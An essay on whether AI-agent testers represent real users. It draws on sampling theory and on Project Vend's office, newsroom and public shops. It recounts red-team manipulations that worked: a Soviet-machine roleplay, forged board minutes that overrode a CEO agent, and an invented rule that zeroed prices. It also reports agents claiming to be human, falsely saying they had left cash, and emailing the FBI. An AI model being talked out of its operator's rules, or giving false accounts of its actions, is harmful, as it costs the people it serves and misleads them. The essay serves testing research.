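# Can human testers represent the users of an AI agent?

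## What does it mean for testers to represent users?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps. It might order stock, change prices or pay out refunds. Its mistakes can cost money or do harm, so the companies that build agents have people test them before the public uses them. The testers are usually whoever is close at hand, often the company's own employees, and many of them try to make the agent fail. Most of the people who use the agent later just want it to do something for them. How much we can learn about these users from the testers' results is a question of sampling, and psychologists were arguing over a version of it in the 1940s.

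Suppose an online shoe shop puts an agent in charge of refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the return rules, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to a person. Before launch, the shop asks its staff to spend an afternoon chatting with the agent. Some ask for their money back on a pair of boots. Others, for fun, claim to own the shop or quote a return rule they just made up.

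An agent's test distribution is the mix of people, requests and situations it encounters during testing. Its operational profile is the mix it encounters in actual use, including the share of each. Red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and an adversarial tester is anyone who takes part in it, whether on assignment or for fun. A good-faith user, such as a customer who wants a refund for leaky boots, isn't trying to make the agent misbehave. The tester pool is everyone who took part in a given test.

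A failure rate is the share of a stated group's conversations or tasks in which a defined failure occurs. The shop has to say what counts as a failure, such as a refund that the rules forbid, and whose conversations it is counting. "The agent's failure rate" has no definite value unless a group is named, because the same agent can fail at very different rates with staff and customers.

### People, aims and situations

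A pool of testers can resemble the users in one respect and not in another, so it helps to compare the people, their aims and their situations separately.

The shop's staff know the return rules, write fluently in the shop's language, and have some idea of what a chat program can do. Some customers write in a second language, some have never heard of an order number, and some bought the boots as a present and don't know what they cost. The shop could reduce these differences in background, language and knowledge by recruiting testers from its mailing list.

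Recruiting testers who resemble the users would not ensure that they have the same aims. A shop's customers may want to buy something, get a refund or bargain for a discount, and a few want to cheat. If the shop recruits a perfect cross-section of its customers but tells them all to break the agent, their aims will not be representative. Staff who conscientiously play honest customers have more realistic aims, but they are not a representative group of people. In one well-documented case, an AI agent ran a shop whose customers were the staff of Anthropic, an AI company, and later reporters from the *Wall Street Journal*. Both the people and their aims were unusual.

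Testers' situations also differ from users', even when the people and their aims match. A tester chats for a few minutes, while a customer with a lost parcel may return every day for two weeks. If the agent refuses to help, the customer loses the money she spent and the tester loses nothing, so the customer may press harder than any tester would, or give up in disgust. The agent may also have different tools in the test, such as a dummy payment system that never rejects a transaction.

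### Sampling situations as well as persons

Discussions of representative samples mostly concern people, but the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that the things people are tested on need to be representative too. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) criticized his colleagues for taking care over whom they tested and hardly any over what they tested them on. In research on whether people can judge intelligence from appearance, one study had 274 judges but only 12 children for them to judge, and another had 323 judges but films of only 15 students. In the extreme case, which a psychologist had taken from a newspaper, a crowd failed to tell a railroad president from a criminal when both sat on a stage. However large the crowd, two faces cannot support a claim about faces in general. Similarly, testers who all ask an AI agent for the same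 refund cannot show how it handles users' requests in general, however many testers there are.

Brunswik's remedy, which he called representative design, was to sample situations from those that a person actually meets. He tested it in a study of one university student. A recorder stopped her at random moments in her daily routine, asked her to estimate the size and distance of whatever she was looking at, and then measured the real values. This produced 174 situations, of which Brunswik analysed 93. The objects ranged in size over about five powers of ten, a spread that an experimenter would have been unlikely to choose, and her estimates still correlated highly with the measurements. The result generalises across the student's day but not to other students, because the study sampled many situations and only one person.

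When a study samples both people and situations, such as judges and the photographs they rate, each finding has two margins of error. In a study by Brunswik, 25 judges rated photographs of 46 people, and he looked for a halo effect, in which a high rating for intelligence goes with a high rating for some other trait. The correlation was .62, with a standard error of .09 for the choice of photographs. When computed separately for each judge, it averaged .57, with a standard error of .04 for the choice of judges. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses the judges' pooled ratings and the second averages their separate correlations. Still, the choice of photographs left about twice as much uncertainty as the choice of judges, although there were nearly twice as many photographs. Brunswik suspected that this was typical. He wrote that individuals are probably much more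 alike than situations are, so the sampling of situations may matter more. That was a conjecture, and the evidence on human variety discussed below is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

Listing every kind of situation and testing each one is a good way to look for failures, but it doesn't yield a representative sample. Brunswik illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologist Crutchfield in which rats pulled strings. The experiment had five variables, including the length of the string and the force needed to pull it, with three levels of each and one rat for each of the 243 combinations. Every combination came up equally often, so the variables were uncorrelated, which makes the analysis easier but is quite unlike a natural environment. A refund test designed this way would include as many customers furious about a shoelace as about an expensive pair of boots.

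A single example of each kind is not enough either. Brunswik criticised a study in which the experimenter had matched each of ten schematic drawings of faces with one real photograph. The photographs also differed in hair, lines and clothing, so nobody could tell whether the judges were responding to the proportions of the face or to these other features. Testers run the same risk when they write one story for "customer with a damaged item" and assume the outcome shows how the agent handles damaged items in general.

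Brunswik wanted researchers to sample both individuals from a defined population and situations from a defined environment, and *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design* (Wolf, 2005) collects the passages in which he asked for this. Wolf also stresses that researchers should interfere little and take situations as they come, including the easy ones and what Brunswik called "a due proportion of risks". Estimating a failure rate requires that proportion, which red-teaming deliberately distorts by seeking out risks.

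Brunswik admitted that the full programme was a formidable task. It is easier for an AI agent in one way, because an agent in use can leave a record of every conversation, and the shop can draw a sample from that record. But the record doesn't exist before launch, when most people would like to know whether their testers represent users.

### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

How much of this matters depends on what the test is for. *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) describes Brunswik's standard as saying that participants and situations should represent the populations to which researchers claim to generalise. A tester who makes a narrower claim therefore has less to represent, and testers may want to make two quite different kinds of claim.

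The first is that the agent can fail in a certain way, and one conversation is enough to show it. If a bored colleague persuades the agent to refund boots that the shop never sold, then the agent can make that mistake, even though no real customer talks like the colleague. The only condition is that the tester used means that customers also have, since a trick that needed a staff login shows only what staff can do. A shop that wants to find failures should care about coverage, which is the share of the possible kinds of failure that the test had a real chance to reveal. A few very odd testers may provide better coverage than a representative sample of its customers.

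The other claim is about how often the agent fails across a population, which here is the shop's customers and their requests over some period. The staff's afternoon of testing does yield a failure rate, but it applies only to staff who were trying to cause trouble. To estimate the rate for customers, the shop needs a representative sample of their conversations, or a skewed sample whose skew it knows well enough to correct mathematically.

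The psychologist Douglas Mook defended unrepresentative research with a similar argument in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). External validity is the extent to which a finding holds beyond the people and setting of the study. Critics faulted laboratory experiments for lacking it, and Mook replied that researchers had never claimed it for many of those experiments. He described four uses of an artificial setting to which the criticism doesn't apply. He was writing about psychology, but all four have counterparts in agent testing.

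- A researcher may ask whether something can happen at all, whether or not it typically does. Most red-teaming is of this kind.
- A theory may predict what ought to happen in the laboratory. The shop's engineers believe that a new rule blocks every refund above a limit, one member of staff gets a larger refund anyway, and the belief is false.
- An effect may turn up even under conditions that ought to prevent it. If the agent muddles the requests of staff who know the rules and write clearly, the shop has good reason to worry about everyone else.
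- The laboratory can produce conditions with no counterpart in real life. Testers can confront the agent with a flood of coordinated false claims before any such thing has happened.

This defence is sound, and it answers the complaint that a red-team finding is worthless because "nobody would really do that". The staff's conversations can show that a failure is possible, but however many of them went wrong, they can't show that it will happen often among customers, because no customers took part in the test. Mook would presumably have agreed, since he excuses a study from representing a population only if the researcher makes no claims about that population.

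The claim "This is now safe" is harder to assess because it sounds like a report of the test. The shop adds a rule and invites the staff back, and they can no longer get a forbidden refund from the agent. The evidence is a list of attempts by people who aren't customers. The claim generalises further than anything else the shop might say, because it covers every conversation that customers will have from now on.

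Mook also offers a reply to this. He held that an artificial sample or setting can strengthen a generalisation. If people who tried hard to cheat the agent failed, it is reasonable to infer that a customer who isn't trying won't cause the failures that take effort to reach, at least if the testers were as skilled and persistent as the worst customers. But the testers' results are weak evidence about failures that a good-faith user can run into without effort. For example, a customer might mention two orders in one message and get a refund for the wrong one. A tester busy impersonating the owner may never have sent a message like that.

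### One narrow group taken for everyone

Mook worried that critics would throw out good studies for failing to generalise, but other psychologists came to worry that their field generalised far too readily. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010; draft 2009), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan asked how far findings about "people" rested on one unusual kind of person, whom they called WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In a count they cited, 96 per cent of the subjects in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12 per cent of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67 per cent of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses.

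Researchers mostly drew their subjects from the countries where they worked. In the same count, 68 per cent of the subjects were from the United States, and 73 per cent of the first authors worked at American universities. A company that tests an agent on its own staff similarly draws its sample from the people nearby.

A narrow sample does no harm if people are all alike in the relevant respect, but they can differ even in something as basic as how they see. Henrich and colleagues revisited a 1960s study of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. Researchers had measured in 16 societies how much longer one line had to be before people saw the two as equal. American undergraduates needed it to be about a fifth longer, the largest difference of any group. For San foragers of the Kalahari, the difference was indistinguishable from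 zero, which means they did not see the illusion. Anyone who had tested only the undergraduates would have reported the most extreme result as a strong and reliable fact about human vision.

This is evidence against Brunswik's guess that individuals are much alike, though perhaps weaker evidence than it first appears. The original researchers suspected that the illusion comes from growing up among the squared corners of modern buildings. If they were right, the people differed because they had lived in different situations.

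Henrich and colleagues expected human beings to share a great deal. They considered a narrow sample a tolerable guide to other populations in two circumstances: when there is good evidence that populations vary little on the trait in question, or when the sample is near the middle of the range. Staff who try to break a refund agent are far from the middle, at least in their aims. The first condition may still hold for some failures. An agent that adds up a certain order wrongly will probably do so for anyone who places that order. But if a failure depends on how a customer words her complaint, the shop can't assume it will affect other customers similarly until it has compared different groups of customers.

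## What happened when AI company staff and journalists were the customers?

In an experiment called Project Vend, an AI ran a shop that served Anthropic's staff and then a newsroom. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, wanted to know whether a language model could manage a business for weeks at a time. They didn't plan it as a study of customers, but much of what happened is hard to interpret without knowing who was shopping. One of the organisers later opened AI-run shops to the public, which allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of customer.

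### The shop in Anthropic's office

The shop was a small fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, during the first half of 2025, the company's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius. Willison's blog post *Project Vend* quoted part of the model's instructions, which told it that it owned a vending machine, that it should make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

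The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. It could also search the web, keep notes and ask for someone to restock the fridge. Its emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesalers without telling it. The customers were real and paid with real money.

Axel Backlund, who founded Andon Labs with Lukas Petersson, described their original plan on *Reality*, a June 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast. They had expected the agent to study which snacks sold well, buy more of those and try a few new ones. They hadn't designed the shop for special orders, but the staff placed them anyway, and odd requests on Slack soon drove most of the activity. The customers had changed the test from whether a model could stock a fridge to whether it could source and price strange objects for people who were trying to persuade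 it.

The best-known of these objects was a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others wanted cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the metal cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when the agent bought a large batch of cubes and then sold them at a loss. Staff also talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave away a few items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff. The agent agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

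Anthropic wrote in its report on this phase that its employees "are not entirely typical customers", because they had tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Some of these attempts failed, with the agent refusing orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It gave in much more easily when people simply wanted a lower price, and Anthropic guessed that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too accommodating.

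Other mistakes did not depend on mischief, and customers in an ordinary office could easily have run into them. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost about $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. On the night of 31 March, during an exchange about restocking, it began claiming to be human. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

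The shop lost money, but we can learn little about either kind of mistake from the total loss, which combines discounts that somebody had to ask for, sales the agent missed and bad purchases that began as a joke. A company that wanted to predict how the agent would do with ordinary customers would have to measure these separately.

### Customers who cheated and customers who helped

Andon Labs soon had agents in other offices. By August 2025 it had installed seven machines at AI companies and firms close to the industry, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). More than 500 people had used them, and the agents had run on six language models. On most days each agent faced several attempts to fool it or make it misbehave. The report doesn't compare these attempts with the number of ordinary requests, so we can't tell what share of conversations they made up.

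In one case from the report, such customers pushed an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 so far that, by its own calculation, it had promised goods that would cost about $493,000 and had taken $40. The agent had announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost a dollar, and it confirmed that this included a Tesla Cybertruck. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these credits, corrected the agent's arithmetic when it offered too few, and ended up with $50,000 in credit for $1,000. The agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

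The agent avoided these losses by asking Andon Labs for guidance and cancelling orders. It asked because someone had questioned whether the scheme was financially viable, and its message mentioned a warning from another person, whom it called a trusted adviser. Andon Labs noted that well-meaning customers often helped in this way, by reminding an agent that it was supposed to make a profit.

The office staff were unusual customers. Many more of them tried to exploit the agent than one would expect of ordinary shoppers, but some also cared about how well its business did. A stranger at a railway station probably wouldn't do either. If a shop moved from an office to a station, it might lose both the customers who try to exploit it and those who give it free advice, and nobody could predict which loss would matter more.

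### A better shopkeeper and bored testers

The second phase was not sharply separated from the first, because the organisers kept altering the system. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the changes. Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced the older model. The agent got new instructions, a database of customers and orders, a web browser, and a display of what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering. The organisers added an agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise, and set up machines in New York and London.

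The agent became much better at ordinary trade. It found products reliably and priced them at a profit, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to a new procedure that required the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. But staff who set out to trick the agent could still do so easily.

During a vote on a name for a new agent, one employee claimed that his whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected as the actual head of the business. Other staff tried to buy gold bars below the market price, or persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji.

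Some of the failures came from messages an honest customer might have sent. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee reported that people were taking things from the fridge without paying, and Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The agent would have made the same mistakes whether or not these staff were joking.

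The new agent was named Seymour Cash and made "CEO", with the job of setting targets for Claudius and keeping it profitable. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away fell by half. But other figures in the same report suggest that having a manager did not make the shop harder to exploit. Seymour Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite its CEO.

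Discounts may also have fallen partly because staff asked for fewer. Anthropic reported that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. If, hypothetically, staff asked for 50 discounts a week and got 40, then a few months later asked for 10 and got 8, discounts would have fallen by 80 per cent even though the agent still granted four in five requests. Anthropic's figure counts the discounts the agent gave, not the ones people requested, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the agent.

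Bored testers are still useful, but their behaviour is evidence about different things. An employee who has given up on getting free tungsten and just wants a drink is much more like an ordinary customer than he was in his first week. The quiet months are therefore better evidence about how the agent handles ordinary trade and worse evidence about how well it resists attack. The staff who do keep attacking have had months of practice, and Anthropic said that they had moved on to new tricks. Failure counts from month one and month eight therefore reflect different tester behaviour, even if the testers are the same people.

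Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that Petersson later said the office machine had been doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". He offered this as praise for the agent, but "boring" could equally describe the customers.

### The newsroom

Anthropic noticed that its staff's red-teaming had slowed down, so it looked for new testers. It chose the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom and let the reporters try the set-ups from both phases. The three-week trial began in mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern, the columnist who hosted it, also stocked the machine by hand. Her article about the trial later appeared in *To Vima*, a Greek newspaper.

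At first only a handful of Stern's colleagues were in the Slack channel, and the agent, again running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, stuck to its rules. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours trying to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages, it gave in and declared a free-for-all. The free-for-all was supposed to end after a day, but another journalist, Rob Barry, told the agent that it was breaking a company rule he had invented and must stop charging for goods, so it set every price to zero.

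Around the same time, the agent agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. Its losses passed $1,000. It told one journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her looking for the money.

After a week the newsroom received the second version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as its CEO. At first it rejected requests for lower prices. Long then returned with a document purporting to prove that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She had also forged the minutes of a board meeting that suspended the CEO's powers and all profit-making. Claudius told Seymour Cash, and after the two agents discussed it, the CEO accepted the board's decision and everything was free again.

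The newsroom was an excellent place to find failures, and Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the experiment, called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers" he had ever seen. We can learn much less from it about how often such failures would occur elsewhere. Few people would send 140 messages to get a free bag of crisps, and even fewer would forge board minutes. Long presumably did it because it was fun and would make a good story, which are not reasons that customers of an ordinary vending machine have.

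It is hard to say what a failure rate would mean in this shop, because the whole newsroom shared one agent with one set of prices. In most chat products each conversation starts afresh, so a person who fools the model affects only their own conversation. Here, once Barry's invented rule had worked, the agent stopped charging everybody, including any colleague willing to pay. One successful deception among hundreds of conversations was enough, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of customers.

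The agent's defences weakened after the channel grew, and the journalists' cunning may be only part of the reason. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, had filled up. As conversations accumulate in the window, the model can lose track of its original goals. If this explanation is right, many honest customers might cause some of the same trouble just by talking a lot.

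A later trial with journalists gives some support to this idea. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* tried to break an Andon Labs agent called Vendo, which was meant to buy things for attendees. It refused to order firearms or marijuana. One editor used an AI model to forge a letter on hotel notepaper with the names of senior staff, which the agent also rejected. But it couldn't keep up with dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, as Lichtenberg recounts. Any busy group of customers could have caused these problems without trying to cheat the agent.

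Agents may have learned to spot forgeries between late 2025 and mid-2026, but the attacks were too different to tell. A single letter is a much weaker attack than a long campaign by a reporter who has been studying corporate coups, and the attackers also stood to gain different things.

Anthropic added no new defences in either phase against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Graham told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic gives to its users. The public product might therefore have done better with the same journalists. How much better is unclear, because a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry might not stop an agent from giving away a PlayStation.

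### What the founders of Andon Labs disagreed about

Petersson and Backlund saw more of these conversations than almost anyone, and they disagreed about how realistic the customers were. When they discussed it in August 2025 on *Autonomous Organizations*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson thought that putting an agent in an AI company's office was probably less realistic than the simulation the project grew out of.

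That simulation is Vending-Bench, a test that Andon Labs released in February 2025. A model runs an imaginary vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee for its location. Other language models play the suppliers, and in the original version their only instructions were to answer emails as a supplier would. Software calculates what the customers buy. Backlund said that being able to chat with customers was by far the biggest difference between the real shops and the simulation, and that it greatly increased hostile input.

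The simulated agents failed even without hostile customers. They misread delivery schedules and forgot orders. In one run, a Claude model decided to close its failing business, and when the simulation kept charging it $2 a day, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. These failures partly support Petersson's view, because they show that a test can be demanding and expose serious faults without customers who try to get free goods.

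Backlund doubted this because he expected people to try to mess with any real-world agent they could chat to. Petersson agreed that they would, but said that if someone installed a vending machine run by a language model and didn't tell anyone, the simulation would predict the results better than a trial in an office full of AI researchers who treat the agent as a mascot.

Backlund and Petersson could both be right, because Backlund was talking about agents that people can chat to, while Petersson's reply concerned a machine whose customers don't know that an AI runs it. They leave open which kind of agent companies will deploy, and the answer will vary. An agent that handles refunds has to talk to customers, for example, while one that only decides how many sandwiches to order doesn't.

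"Realistic" can also refer either to how many customers attack the agent or to what the attacks are like. Even if Backlund is right that attacks occur everywhere, he could be wrong to treat an AI lab as typical, because a bored teenager won't necessarily try the same tricks as a machine-learning engineer. Backlund said that the agent usually withstood attempts of one or two messages, but that a story built up over ten or more always worked. If ordinary customers give up after two messages, most will never reach the weakness that Long exploited.

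In the same month, Andon Labs admitted that its choice of sites may "sacrifice some realism". It considered this the right trade-off for now because the office staff provided plenty of free testing, and said it might move to less hostile settings if models became aware of their unusual situation. This is sensible for a company that mainly wants to find failures, but it would be a poor approach for measuring how often they occur.

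When a host of Latent Space asked the founders how people differed from the simulation, Backlund said, "Humans are just out of distribution," meaning that real people did things the simulation had never contained. The host added that this was especially true of people at Anthropic who were trying to test Claude. Petersson replied that the distribution of humans there "is very narrow", so the customers were similar to one another even though they differed from the simulation. He said Anthropic's staff became the customers because he and Backlund feared that vandals would wreck a machine in a public place, and because they already worked with Anthropic, which had space.

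Andon Labs has since made the simulation harsher. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year, draws on lessons from the real shops, and includes delays and suppliers who act against the agent's interests. Adding dishonest suppliers is useful, but it doesn't settle the founders' disagreement about customers.

### Shops that anyone could enter

Two businesses that Andon Labs opened to the public in April 2026 give some evidence on both views. One was Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that sells books, candles and snacks. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported that Luna, the agent in charge, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a budget of less than $100,000, and failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

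Customers tested the agent, Luna. A staff member said the most consistent thing people did when they walked up to the till was try to bargain with Luna, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes a visitor, Elliot Lee, who had heard about the shop and came to explore the agent's limits. He tried to get the price of a $75 hoodie down and to find out how the agent had set it, but failed at both.

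This supports Backlund, since these customers were members of the public and they started haggling almost at once. But the shop's setup encouraged haggling, because customers had to pick up a telephone and talk to Luna to buy anything. Andon Labs had no technical need for the telephone but wanted people to experience paying an AI. Many customers had also come because of the AI. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post that Luna wrote 13 days after the opening, acknowledged that curiosity brought in some of them. Axios found that others learned about the agent only as they walked in, but they too had to speak to it to buy something. No one has yet tested Petersson's condition, a machine whose customers don't know what runs it.

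Bargaining also differs from red-teaming, since someone who asks for 10 per cent off a hoodie is an ordinary customer who wants to pay less. The accounts by Sources and Axios describe nothing like Long's forged minutes. In hindsight, the office staff's many requests for discounts therefore seem to be the part of their behaviour that was most like the public's. An agent that granted such requests would lose money in both places, and Anthropic's testers had found that weakness within weeks.

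The other business, a café in Stockholm, fits Petersson's view better. Human baristas make and serve the coffee, while an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, handles the ordering and most other decisions. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post by Andon Labs describing Mona's mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for fresh sandwiches. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, and it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its errors. No customer had tricked it into these mistakes. They look much more like the failures in Vending-Bench than those in the newsroom, as one would expect when customers can buy coffee from a barista instead of dealing with the agent.

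Neither shop has provided measurements. The remark about bargaining comes from one employee, and nobody has published a count. Andon Labs chose which stories about Mona to tell, and it probably favored striking mistakes like the 120 eggs over small ones like a slightly wrong price.

The financial accounts are not much help either. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken just over $5,700 since mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reported that both businesses were still struggling to make a profit some months later, and put the boutique's rent at $7,500 a month. iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes a visit to the boutique in April, when it had few customers. A shop with high rent and few customers can lose money without anyone cheating it, whereas a fridge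 in an office has no such rent. Comparing the boutique's losses with the newsroom's therefore doesn't show that the public is just as hard on an agent as reporters are.

### Why the effect of the customers can't be isolated

Whenever the customers changed between these shops, other things changed too, so comparing the shops doesn't show how each group of customers alone affected the agent.

| Shop | Model | Set-up | Customers |
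|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | One agent with basic tools | Staff of one office, new to the agent |
| Anthropic, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Better tools, new instructions, extra agents | Staff in three cities, many with months of practice |
| Newsroom, first week | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Based on phase one | A handful of journalists, then nearly 70 |
| Newsroom, later weeks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Based on phase two, with a CEO agent | The same newsroom, now experienced |
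| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Human staff, telephone at the till | The public, some drawn by publicity |
| Andon Café | Google's Gemini | Human baristas | The public |

The two phases at Anthropic had roughly the same customers, but the model, tools and instructions changed, and the customers grew practised and bored. The public shops differ from the office in almost every way, including what they sell.

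The best comparison is between Anthropic's office and the newsroom, because the reporters received the set-ups that Anthropic had used. With the phase-two set-up, Anthropic's shops mostly stopped losing money, while the newsroom's shop was giving everything away within a couple of weeks. The difference in customers probably explains much of this, but Anthropic's staff had also been playing with the agent for months and the novelty had worn off, whereas the journalists were in their first weeks. Publicity may have helped the journalists too, since Anthropic had disclosed in June that its agent could be talked into discounts. Anthropic's profits also covered several shops over several months, while the newsroom had one shop for a few weeks.

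The trial also took place in only one newsroom. The seventy journalists shared a single agent with a single history, so they count as one case of how newsrooms treat such agents. Brunswik made the same complaint about the large crowd that judged two faces on a stage. If Long had been on holiday, the second version might have held firm until the trial ended, and Stern would have reported that the agent ran the vending machine surprisingly well.

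A cleaner experiment would give identical copies of one agent to several offices of each kind, for the same length of time. Even then, the customers would adapt their behavior to the agent they were given. Andon Labs also ran a machine at xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, and Petersson said on The Cognitive Revolution that people there tried to jailbreak the agent much as Anthropic's staff did. But he had the impression, without figures to support it, that Grok was harder to fool and that xAI's staff might be making more sophisticated attempts as a result, while Anthropic's staff treated the more emotional Claude as a kind of pet. If he was right, a company that replaces its model also changes how its testers behave, and a fall in failures after an upgrade will reflect both changes.

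## How do testers differ from the people who use AI systems?

Project Vend's customers became testers mainly because they worked where the fridge was. AI companies also deliberately recruit their own employees, invited experts and paid crowdworkers as testers, and government bodies run tests too. Each way of recruiting favours certain people, and instructions and pay shape what those people do. Users are harder to describe, because what somebody typed doesn't always show what they wanted. Some users have reported conversations because the AI did something they disliked, and these conversations have surprisingly little in common with those of testers.

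### How people become testers

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that employees who test their own company's AI usually have secure jobs and know how models work. But they may not be free to refuse the work, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from discussing the results in public. They may also know little about law, history or other languages, and their employer is unlikely to reward them for learning. The four researchers, who work at Microsoft, wrote from general observation, so we can't tell how common any of this is. As a precedent, they cite social media companies, which first relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful posts and often underestimated the harm that women and minorities faced.

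Companies invite outside experts for what they know. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI asks which questions about a model are still open and who might misuse it, then looks for people who can help answer them. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, it was more concerned about misinformation and bias.

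Recruiting experts as testers is a sensible way to find failures, since a chemist can recognise a dangerous answer that most users would take for gibberish. But the tests then reflect the risks the company already worries about. OpenAI tries to avoid this by letting some testers choose what to test, and outside testers have found problems that could affect any user. For example, they found that GPT-4o, a model that can talk, sometimes imitated its user's voice without being asked to.

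Experts who accept an invitation to test a model also differ from its typical users. More than 50 experts helped to test GPT-4 before its release, and according to Gillespie and colleagues, most had a background in cybersecurity or in keeping abuse off online platforms. Companies may reward them with prestige, job opportunities or free use of the model instead of money. Anyone who accepts those terms can presumably afford to work without pay, and is probably more interested in AI than the average user.

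Experts also don't always test what users get. OpenAI sometimes gives them an early version without safety measures, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this version doesn't represent the safety of the finished product. Some testers work in the ordinary app, while others have a special screen that shows several answers to each question side by side, which gives them more chances to notice a bad answer than a user who sees only one.

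### Fifty workers and 31,000 attacks

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of 22 practitioners, notes that much industrial red-teaming takes place in confidential settings. We therefore know only about the tester pools whose organisers chose to describe them, and these may well be better than average.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is one of the oldest and best descriptions of testers. For this early Anthropic project, the researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all of them through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The models they tested are long obsolete, but companies still have to decide whom to recruit and how to pay them.

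Only 115 of the workers answered a survey about themselves. About four in five of them were white, and about two thirds had a degree, roughly twice the share among Americans in general. None gave an age under 25, two were 65 or over, and one identified as Hispanic.

A few workers made most of the attacks, so even a complete survey of the workers would not have shown what kinds of people most of the attacks came from. About 50 people, or 15 per cent of the testers, made roughly 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks. They made more than 600 attacks each, while everybody else made fewer than 30 each. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check who the 50 were. Workers could choose to do more sets of conversations after the first, and those who gave feedback said they enjoyed the task, so the most active testers were probably people who liked making an AI say horrible things or liked earning money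 this way.

The pay may have affected the attacks too. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, however long it took, so they could earn more per hour by working faster. Some used a template. They asked for an insulting word that began with a certain letter and referred to a certain group, then changed the letter or the group and asked again. This produced many attacks with very little variety. A user who wants a refund has no reason to repeat the request hundreds of times with small changes in wording.

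Ganguli and colleagues told the workers to "make the AI behave badly" and left the choice of topic fairly open. They also encouraged workers to pick subjects they could tolerate, so coverage of unpleasant subjects depended on which workers could tolerate them. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, although the training data had included some code. When the researchers informally attacked the models themselves, they succeeded by asking the model to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack that was missing from the workers' data.

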